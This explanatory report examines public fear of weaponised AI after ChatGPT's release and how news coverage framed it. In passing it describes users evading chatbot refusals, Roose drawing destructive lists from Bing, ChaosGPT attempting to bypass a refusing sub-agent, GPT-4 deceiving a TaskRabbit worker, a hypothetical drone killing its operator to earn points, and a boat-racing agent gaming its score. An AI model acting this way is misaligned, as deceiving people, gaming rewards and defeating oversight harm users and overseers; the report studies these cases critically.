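# Public fear of weaponised AI in 2022 and 2023 and its effect on how chatbots were released and regulated

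## ChatGPT's release and what people meant by weaponised AI

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it free to the public on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within five days. Over the next year, scientists, politicians and journalists argued about whether such chatbots would help people hack, deceive or kill on a large scale. Weaponised AI means an AI system that someone deliberately uses to attack people, computers or institutions. Its worst form, catastrophic misuse, would kill many people or disable essential services.

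AI companies changed how they released their systems during 2023, and governments began to write rules for them. Commercial rivalry, embarrassment over bad answers and existing privacy law all influenced these decisions, so it is unclear how much public fear of weaponised AI contributed. Answering that question requires knowing precisely what people feared and what the chatbots of the time could do.

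### How a chatbot produces an answer

ChatGPT writes its answers using a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from October 2023, divides the training into two phases. In pre-training, the program works through millions or billions of documents and predicts which word comes next. Its predictions are random at first, but they improve as each mistake leads to a small adjustment of the program's internal numbers. To write an answer, the trained program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats.

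Fine-tuning makes this word-predictor behave like an assistant. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from the model. A second program learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the chatbot towards answers that the program scored highly. Neither phase checks whether a statement is true. OpenAI acknowledged this, and added that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

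### What ChatGPT could and could not do at launch

*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) recounts that on the first day, people had ChatGPT debug code, write a recipe for healthy cookies, draft a sitcom script and do their homework. Each task took about a second. ChatGPT could not cite its sources and had almost no information about events after 2021. In *Communications of the ACM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported that it could not reliably count to four or work out the order of events in a story.

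Early ChatGPT could do some difficult tasks, but not reliably. Axios' *How ChatGPT became the next big thing* (2023) mentioned a research experiment in which it narrowly passed all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, lists passing professional licensing exams and writing working software among the things that leading systems could not reliably do when ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT often gave good answers, but a user without expertise could not easily tell which ones were good. This matters for misuse because a swindler can spot a clumsy email and discard it, while a novice following a faulty laboratory instruction may never find out which step was wrong.

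ChatGPT also only returned text, so any attack needed a person or other software to carry it out. It had safeguards, but OpenAI warned at launch that the model would sometimes obey harmful instructions and that a separate content filter would miss some of the results. Marcus and Davis noted that users soon got past the refusals by phrasing their requests indirectly.

### Why free access changed the debate

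Little of the technology underlying ChatGPT was new. OpenAI already had GPT-3, an earlier language model, and Marcus and Davis did not think ChatGPT was particularly more powerful than earlier versions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar point. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, considered this view incomplete and drew attention to the user's experience.

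OpenAI had been far more cautious with GPT-2, a much weaker model than ChatGPT's. In 2019 it first published only the smallest version, then released the larger ones in stages. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The fear of misuse was therefore at least three years old when OpenAI made ChatGPT, a stronger system, free to use. The company did not expect much to come of the launch. Willison (2025) quotes a report that it had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 before changing its mind in November.

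ChatGPT's release meant that anyone with a web browser could ask for a threatening letter or a computer virus and post the reply online. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that easier access brings more users, including more malicious ones, and affects how well anyone can intervene. But probing by many users can also expose flaws, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) observes. Two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta had released a public demo of Galactica, its language model for science, and withdrew the demo within days after users showed what the model would make up. A screenshot of an alarming answer shows only that the chatbot will produce the text, not whether the text would help anyone do harm.

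OpenAI offered free access to ChatGPT through a website but kept the model on its own computers, where it could watch for misuse and close accounts. Some other developers publish a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot take the weights back. However, the UK government's paper pointed out that a hosted service may require less skill and equipment from an attacker.

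### Three fears that the coverage often merged

In 2023, Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* gathered headlines including ones about a chatbot that wants to be alive, an AI that could kill humans, and a robot that could take the reader's job. One way to sort such worries is by whether anyone intends harm.

Weaponised AI means that somebody deliberately uses an AI system to harm others. For example, a fraudster asks for a convincing letter from a bank, and the system writes it. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and cannot stop, which is dangerous even if every user is well-meaning. Everyday harm includes a chatbot inventing a drug dosage that a patient believes, or a student handing in an essay that the chatbot wrote, which is dishonest but not an attack on anyone.

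Researchers had separated deliberate harm from other harms before ChatGPT existed. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) lists falsehoods that a model produces by error under one heading, and fraud, disinformation campaigns and malicious code under another, "malicious uses". *The AI risk repository* (2024) started from a later version of that scheme. The boundaries between other categories have varied. The UK government's paper sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups loss of control with ordinary unreliability, as two kinds of malfunction. Some cases combine misuse with loss of control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes deliberately releasing an AI agent that nobody controls as one form of malicious use.

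Sorting these harms had practical consequences, since closing a fraudster's account does not stop a chatbot from inventing a dosage. It also shaped what politicians discussed. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, an introduction to the November 2023 meeting, focused on misuse and loss of control and left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to other forums.

### Fraud, hacking, propaganda and biological or chemical attack

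How much of an attack a chatbot can supply varies greatly with the kind of attack. In fraud, text makes up most of the attack. A phishing email, which tricks the reader into giving up a password or money, needs only to be plausible, and language models are designed to produce plausible text. Propaganda is similar, although human writers were already cheap to hire. The UK government's paper acknowledged this and said the added danger lay in volume and in messages tailored to individual readers.

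Hacking is harder, because malicious code has to run and get past defences that other people keep improving. In October 2023 the UK government judged that models were saving skilled attackers time but that their help was still limited, because they often made things up. Hacking would count as catastrophic misuse only in severe cases, such as an attack that shut down a power grid or a hospital system.

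Biological and chemical attack is the furthest removed from what a chatbot can produce, because the attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. It also has the highest possible death toll, which explains its prominence in the debate. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that groups that want mass death do exist and that AI could give more people the skill to cause it. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery program to seek out toxicity and obtained 40,000 candidate chemical agents in six hours. This is weak evidence about what ChatGPT could do for a novice, because the program was a specialised molecule designer, not a chatbot, and it produced a list of candidates with all the chemistry still to do.

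Autonomous weapons are a separate subject. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss them under military competition between states, apart from malicious use. Changes to OpenAI's public website would not have altered an army's plans for drones.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Whether a chatbot is dangerous depends on what the attacker could have done without it. How much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than without it is called uplift.

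Suppose researchers ask 300 people who have never done any plumbing to mend a dripping tap within an hour, and split them at random into groups of 100. With no help, 20 succeed. With a search engine, 50 succeed. With a search engine and a chatbot, 55 succeed. The third group's success rate is 35 percentage points higher than the first group's, but the search engine alone accounts for 30 of those points. The chatbot's own uplift is 5 points. With groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from about −9 to +19 points, so the chatbot might have made no difference.

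Marginal risk is the risk a system adds across society beyond what search engines, books and existing software already allow. It depends on the number of attempts as well as the rate of success. If 1,000 people a year try to mend a tap and 500 succeed, a chatbot that raises the success rate to 55 per cent and encourages another 200 people to try would increase the number of repairs to 660. Only 50 of the 160 extra repairs would come from uplift among the original thousand. A small uplift can therefore go with a larger marginal risk if the tool attracts people who would not otherwise have tried. Better defences reduce marginal risk.

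*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a procedure for assessing the added risk from models with public weights. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they added that this did not make the studies wrong. According to the UK government's paper, studies of biology and chemistry did not yet control for web search, so nobody could tell whether chatbots added anything to what a search already provided. Much of the alarm of 2023 therefore came before the measurements that could have confirmed or eased it.

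Measuring uplift is harder than the tap example suggests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that people in the comparison group may use a chatbot after hours or see AI-generated text in ordinary search results. Researchers also define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some count any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next.

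### Timeline, 2022 to 2023

- Early 2022: OpenAI finishes training the GPT-3.5 models and starts building a chatbot.
- March 2022: Researchers publish the drug-discovery experiment on toxic molecules.
- 4 April 2022: Google introduces PaLM, a large language model.
- November 2022: Meta puts Galactica online and withdraws the demonstration within days.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 23 January 2023: Microsoft announces a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly up to $10 billion.
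- 2 February 2023: News reports put ChatGPT's users at 100 million.
- 6 February 2023: Google announces a rival chatbot, Bard.
- 24 February 2023: Meta introduces LLaMA, a language model for researchers; its weights soon spread online.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI introduces GPT-4, and the AI company Anthropic introduces its chatbot Claude.
- 22 March 2023: An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
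- 30 March 2023: A developer releases AutoGPT, software that lets a language model attempt tasks in several steps.
- 31 March 2023: Italy's data protection authority announces a temporary block on ChatGPT.
- 30 May 2023: Hundreds of experts and public figures sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 18 July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2 with public weights.
- 25 October 2023: The UK government publishes its discussion paper on frontier AI.
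- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1 November 2023: The AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park in England.
- 6 December 2023: Google introduces its Gemini models.
- 8 December 2023: European Union negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

The order of events alone cannot show why a company made a decision. A company that tightened its rules in April 2023 did so after the open letter, but also after Italy's block on ChatGPT and two rival launches. Attributing a decision to fear of weaponised AI requires the reasons people gave at the time, some sign that they acted on those reasons, and grounds for thinking that the other pressures would not have led to the same decision.

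| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements, such as open letters and testimony | What did prominent people say they feared, and when? | Whether they were right, and whether anyone acted on it |
| News analysis | How much coverage was there, and which frame (danger, profit, progress) did it make prominent? | What readers took from it |
| Opinion surveys | How many people were worried, and about what? | Where the worry came from |
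| Experiments on readers | Does a particular message change what people think? | Whether the effect lasts outside the experiment |
| Misuse records, including companies' threat reports on the abuse they detect | Which harms can investigators trace to an AI system? | Misuse that nobody detected or disclosed |
| Controlled tests | How much uplift did a given model provide on a given task? | Whether real attackers would try, and how later models would do |
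| Official documents | What did governments and companies decide, and what reasons did they give? | Motives they kept to themselves |

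## The warnings and news stories that carried the fear

### Weaponisation before ChatGPT

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published the experiment on toxic molecules in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022), the work began when a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the researchers to a conference and asked them to consider security concerns in their field. The team altered a drug-discovery program built by Urbina's employer, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals.

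The researchers were addressing their own profession. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from one co-author's university, presented the result as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to search for drugs. This is a fear of weaponised AI in the strict sense, because the danger comes from a person who wants to poison people.

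A month later, Chris von Csefalvay objected in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. If he is right, an attacker who can choose from known poisons gains little from thousands of untested candidates, unless their novelty helps, for instance by defeating checks designed for known agents.

Nobody withdrew the result, but some descriptions of it became less accurate. Tech Brew (2022) wrote that such programs could develop "bioweapons", but the experiment concerned poisons, not germs. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, later cited the result in a passage about engineered pandemics in its web overview of AI risks. The citation comes just after a claim that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens, although the 2022 experiment involved neither chatbots nor pathogens.

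The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had put weaponisation first on a list of dangers before ChatGPT existed. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) names eight hazards that might contribute to an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. It warns that weaponisation could be an "on-ramp" to the others. Its evidence for this hazard is a single sentence citing the toxic-molecule paper and an AI system for aerial combat. Most of the other hazards involve no attacker, such as people losing skills they have handed over to machines, or AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. The paper calls all eight hazards "speculative" and mentions single-digit percentage estimates of existential risk from AI over the next century.

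The Center's shorter public list, which DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk* reproduces, still lists weaponisation first, followed by misinformation. In June 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the eight hazards with four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competition between companies or states, accidents in organisations, and rogue AIs. Weaponisation, previously covered in a few lines, now took up much of a long chapter. The Center also kept attackers and uncontrolled machines under separate headings, while many news stories from the same months did not distinguish between them.

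### The Bing chatbot's "shadow self"

Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in early February 2023. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, chatted with it for two hours and published the transcript on 16 February. His column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), described how the chatbot wrote about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, declared its love for him, and advised him to leave his wife. Fortune (2023) noted that the exchange reached the newspaper's front page. LBC, a British radio station, added in the headline of its report, *Rogue AI chatbot declares love for user* (2023), that the chatbot wanted to steal nuclear codes.

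The transcript, which McGregor (2023) annotated in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* for a public database of AI incidents, shows what led up to the codes. Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a personality that people hide, and asked what the chatbot's was like. It replied that it might not have one. He asked it to try anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible. It gave a disclaimer that this was only an experiment, then produced lines about wanting to be free and alive.

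Roose then asked the chatbot to list destructive acts. A list appeared and then vanished, probably because a separate safety program removed it. He asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical, and got six examples, including deleting Bing's own files and running scam accounts. When he finally asked for something "darker", that answer vanished too. The only record of it is his bracketed summary, which mentions making a deadly virus, setting people against each other until they kill, and stealing nuclear codes.

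LBC told its readers that Roose had asked hypothetical questions, but it also said the chatbot had a "secret desire for unleashing nuclear war", which is not in Roose's summary.

McGregor compares the chatbot to an improvising comedian, who accepts a partner's premise and adds to it. Each of Roose's questions made a dark continuation more likely. Another part of the transcript supports this reading. When Roose asked about the people who built it, the chatbot named Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, and told an anecdote about a cake ruined by salt. Roose could not find them on the companies' websites, and what the chatbot said about a virus is no more credible than that anecdote.

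LBC's word "rogue" describes a loss of control, while the virus and the codes are examples of weaponised AI, though nobody in the story was attacking anyone. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes* (2023) quotes Roose on a different worry, that the technology would learn how to influence its users. McGregor's explanation doesn't remove that worry, because text can persuade a reader even if nobody means it. One deleted answer did come close to a realistic attack, because by Roose's account it described persuading bank employees to give up customers' details. The transcript needed no correction, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days.

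### The pause letter

On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale dangers from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

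The letter expresses most of its alarm in four questions about whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and untruth, automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation. The words "weapon", "attack" and "misuse" do not appear. Even the question about propaganda refers only to machines spreading it, not to people using machines to do so. The letter criticises the laboratories for racing to build minds that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Its main fear is loss of control, along with a worry about jobs. It comes closest to addressing deliberate misuse in its proposed remedies, which include ways to mark synthetic content and to track leaked models.

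The letter's footnotes refer to weapons indirectly, by citing Hendrycks and Mazeika's list and the 2021 paper on harm from language models that has a heading for malicious uses. The Future of Life Institute addressed the subject openly on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It answered the objection that human-level AI is hype by saying that existing systems are already dangerous, partly because malicious people can use them.

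That reply includes three examples. The first, the toxic-molecule experiment, concerns weaponised AI. The second, a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into completing a check meant to keep out bots, is closer to loss of control. The third, a news report of a suicide after conversations with a chatbot, involves no attacker. A doubter who accepted all three would have reason to worry about AI, but little reason to think that a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would address any of them.

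The institute argued for a joint pause on the grounds that the laboratories would like to stop but feared falling behind, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this competitive pressure. Signatories had their own reasons. Some members of the engineers' association IEEE signed because people could abuse freely distributed systems in too many ways. Gary Marcus also signed, though he had just been documenting how badly ChatGPT counted. The institute's staff had drafted the text with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, so their signatures are poor evidence of which danger each had in mind.

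OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said an earlier version had wrongly described OpenAI as training GPT-5. Bill Gates doubted that a pause by one group would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought six months was far too short. Other critics considered the letter's scenarios remote. The letter also leaked early, and the institute had to deal with false signatures that people then added.

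### ChaosGPT

AutoGPT, software that carries out multi-step tasks, appeared at the end of March 2023. Within days, someone gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and named the result ChaosGPT.

VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. It started a second AI agent to do more research, but that agent produced a response saying it was focused on peace. Attempts to get around this failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching. At that point, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The video reached more people, with more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

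This was weaponised AI by intent, since a person had asked for mass killing, seriously or as a joke. Some coverage left that person out. IFLScience opened its story by regretting to inform readers that an AI program was trying, at that very moment, to destroy humanity, which made a user's instruction look like the program's own goal.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* acknowledges that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to use dangerous weapons. But it argues that if an AI system capable of severe harm ever becomes widely available, a single user who asks for that harm is enough. That is a fair point about future systems, though the experiment adds little to it beyond showing that somebody would ask. The experiment shows even less about the best models of the time if the program ran on GPT-3.5, as The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy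 humanity with AI* reports. The Center's web overview says it ran on GPT-4.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his research on neural networks, the technology behind language models. On 1 May, Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Hinton was leaving Google after more than a decade so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

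The coverage focused mainly on Hinton's remark that it was hard to see how to "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things". Fortune (2023) attributed his regret about his life's work to how people could misuse AI. The Hill's *Top scientist quits Google, issues AI warning* (2023) also mentioned bad actors in its headline, but the article placed him among critics who feared "unintended consequences", such as disinformation and lost jobs.

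Beyond the worries in the quotation, the German broadcaster DW reported that Hinton feared convincing fake images and text would leave people unable to tell what was true, and that he was alarmed by five years of progress. DW also credited him with the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which appears word for word in the pause letter, which he had not signed. *The New York Times* had quoted the letter in its own report, so DW may have taken the phrase from that report.

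Hinton offered expert judgement. In his famous remark, he named no weapon and did not estimate what a chatbot would add to an attacker's existing means. His judgement still carries some weight because he knew the technology as well as anyone, and the charge that such warnings were marketing is less plausible for a man who had just left the company. As *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* notes, he soon clarified that he thought Google had acted responsibly, so readers who had taken his departure as an accusation against his employer were mistaken.

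### The Statement on AI Risk

Hinton did sign the next public warning, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May. The signatories declared in 22 words that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders.

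The sentence does not describe how AI might cause extinction. It uses pandemics and nuclear war to indicate how important the risk is, and nothing in the wording suggests that AI would cause either. A reader who remembered the stolen nuclear codes or the toxic molecules could easily have missed this, and the Center's own publicity made the mistake easier to make. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the two risks rather than their priority.

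Lower in the same release, Hendrycks lists malicious use among the "immediate" risks of AI, then turns to the further danger that future AIs could threaten human existence. So the Statement's organiser did worry about weaponised AI, but in explaining the Statement he treated it as separate from the danger named in the text. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who had pushed for the Statement, told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that he was not attached to one kind of risk, though he thought extinction through systems that get out of control was the most controversial.

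The Statement was deliberately vague because Hendrycks wanted experts who disagreed about the specific risks, or about what to do, to be able to sign the same sentence. He told Roose that a long list of proposals would dilute the message. He also thought that many people had worried only in private. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes an introductory note saying that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the Statement was meant to open up discussion.

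Others signed as a precaution. The environmental writer Bill McKibben recalled how the world had ignored early warnings about climate change, and thought it would be smart to think AI through in advance. Hendrycks said nobody was blaming GPT-4 or ChatGPT in their current form. He compared the signatories to nuclear scientists of the 1930s urging care before anyone had built a bomb.

The Statement's vagueness also made it easy to sign. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the pause letter, which would have obliged them to pause some of their work, but senior people at all three companies endorsed the Statement, which proposed no remedy. Sceptics told Roose that AI was too immature to threaten humanity's existence, and that biased and incorrect answers were the more pressing problem. Roose observed that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how the predicted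 disruption would happen. Without a mechanism, there was no specific claim for critics to test or signatories to correct. A signature is evidence that someone took extinction seriously, but not that they feared terrorists using chatbots.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

Two days after the Statement, news sites picked up a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had given in London in May. According to a summary published by the host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, Hamilton described a simulation in which a drone was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator's final approval. It earned points for each site destroyed. When the operator refused permission, he said, the drone killed the operator. After the trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's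 orders.

None of it had happened. South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* dates the first reports to Thursday (1 June). Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a notice that the society had added to its website by 2 June. In the notice, Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

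The story involved a weapon, not chatbots, but the fear in it was loss of control, since the drone turns against the people who armed it. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* connected it with the *Terminator* films and then with the pause letter, quoting the letter's line about profound risks, although the letter never mentions weapons. The headline of PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* reverses the original story, but the article's web address still describes the drone going rogue and killing its operator.

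Hamilton said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. The Center's web overview gives this some support. It describes a program trained on a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race, so software does sometimes gain points at the expense of its task. But The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks. No one can answer that with a thought experiment, because its author decides which safeguards the drone has.

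## What studies of news coverage found

Famous stories such as the Bing transcript and the drone that "killed" its operator may not represent what people read on an ordinary day. Researchers can check this with content analysis, in which they collect a large number of articles, sort them by set rules and count the results. Several teams did this for the period around ChatGPT's launch and came to different conclusions about whether news coverage had become more alarming.

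### How often articles mentioned danger

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Eight of the sites were American, five British and five Indian, and they included the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and BuzzFeed. The researchers left out sites that require a subscription, so Roose's column in *The New York Times* is missing. The articles run to 31 May 2023, a period that includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but not the drone story.

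A computer program then tagged each of the 49,120 sentences that mention AI with the kinds of situation the sentence describes. For example, the program applied the tag Warning to "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" because it contains the word "warning". It then marked the artists as the speaker and the use of AI-generated images as the topic. The tag records only that somebody is warning about something, not whether the journalist agrees.

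The researchers picked out 19 tags connected with danger, such as Risky situation, Weapon, Attack and Theft. The share of articles with at least one of these tags rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent afterwards. That comparison is flawed because the later articles also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8) and so had more chances to receive a danger tag. The share of danger tags among all tags, which avoids this problem, also rose, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent.

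A danger tag does not show whether AI is the threat or the remedy, since an article about software that catches fraudsters is also full of danger words. Two people therefore read 400 sentences with danger tags, half from before the launch and half from after it, and judged what part AI played in each. One coder judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the sentences from before the launch and 64 per cent of those from after it. The other coder's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. They agreed on more than three-quarters of the sentences, and the change is much too large to be due to chance in the sampling. This is better evidence of a darker tone than the tags are, because a person read each sentence.

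Ryazanov and colleagues trace the change to sentences that described particular abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in school exams, and sentences that mentioned AI risks or dangers without specifying them. The vague sentences rose from 13 to 28 per cent of the sample by one coder's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. That increase made up between two-fifths and half of the whole rise.

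### More articles or more alarming articles

The abstract of the same paper reports a tenfold increase in media attention, but the article counts in the paper's text show a 6.4-fold increase, from 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it.

People came across far more frightening articles about AI in 2023 mainly because news outlets published far more articles about AI. Before the launch, about 50 articles a month touched on danger (37.7 per cent of 132). After it, about 377 did (44.8 per cent of 842). If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317. The growth in coverage therefore accounts for about 267 of the 327 extra danger articles a month, and the higher danger share for only about 60.

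Some of the shift in tone may also come from a change in which newsrooms covered AI. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before the launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little about AI until then. A site that started covering AI after the launch could raise the average level of alarm even if no other site changed its tone.

Business news seems to have driven the early growth in coverage. Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage of ChatGPT picked up only in January and February 2023, around the time BuzzFeed announced it would use the technology, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing and Google announced Bard. On American television, business channels gave chatbots more time than cable news channels, and CNBC gave them the most.

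In *Hallucinating a political future*, Yadlin and Marciano (2024) identified 16,600 English-language items about ChatGPT from its first year and looked for the days with the most coverage. The first peak, on 7 February, came with Google's launch of Bard, the second, on 2 May, with the news that Hinton had left Google, and the third, on 16 May, with Sam Altman's testimony before the US Senate. Coverage seems to have grown first because of competition between companies and later because of warnings as well.

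### Which dangers the articles named

A rise in danger words could mean journalists were writing more about terrorists using chatbots, or more about lost jobs. The individual tags that Ryazanov and colleagues counted help narrow this down. The table shows how often each tag occurred per 10,000 tags of all kinds.

| Tag | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Risky situation | 23.7 | 44.3 |
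| Being at risk | 22.5 | 31.1 |
| Weapon | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Attack | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Killing | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| Catastrophe | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| All 19 danger tags | 175.8 | 219.5 |

The first three tags account for the entire net rise. The other sixteen made up about 1.2 per cent of all tags in both periods, and the changes for Weapon, Attack, Killing and Catastrophe are small enough that they could be due to chance. The Weapon tag rose from 55 occurrences to 425, but coverage as a whole grew at about the same rate. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do most human tasks as well as people, also stayed at about 1.9 per cent. Journalists reported more warnings and more talk of risk, but did not give a larger share of their sentences to weapons or mass death. Fraud was the exception among deliberate attacks. Human coders noticed the increase,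 which the tags could miss because a sentence about a scam email need not contain any word for a weapon.

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had a language model list the harms in each. About 38 per cent of the articles (16,312) reported at least one harm. Of these, 50.6 per cent described harm to society, mostly economic harm such as lost jobs, followed by deception and manipulation, especially in politics. Legal matters such as privacy and discrimination appeared in 32.9 per cent, and existential risks, including loss of control, in 7.24 per cent.

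This scheme puts help with chemical or biological weapons under "content safety", together with child abuse material, sexual harassment and incitement to violence. The whole category covers 8.29 per cent of the articles that reported harm, and weapons may account for only part of that. These figures are rough, because the language model put 14.6 per cent of a test sample into plainly wrong categories. The researchers also dropped six categories that the model handled badly, including system and operational risks, which may have contained stories about hacking.

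The best-known figure for Britain is harder to interpret. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 UK newspaper headlines from January to May 2023 into six themes. The largest, "Impending Danger", accounted for 37 per cent of the headlines, while 26 per cent explained the technology and 13 per cent were about useful applications. But the danger theme included both a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", so the 37 per cent combines different fears.

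Roe and Perkins put 11 per cent of headlines under another theme, "Capabilities – Negative", which they define as unethical techniques for committing crimes or harming others. This theme looks closer to weaponised AI, but none of their examples involves an attacker. The examples are a wrong answer from Bard that sent Google's shares down, a mayor who threatened to sue because ChatGPT had said he had been convicted of bribery, and a chatbot that failed a French philosophy exam.

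The British headlines also begin after the launch, so they cannot show whether 37 per cent was unusual. Journalists had written about AI's risks for years. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for healthcare, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dennis Nguyen found explicit references to risk in 47 per cent of articles centred on AI, in a mostly American sample from before ChatGPT.

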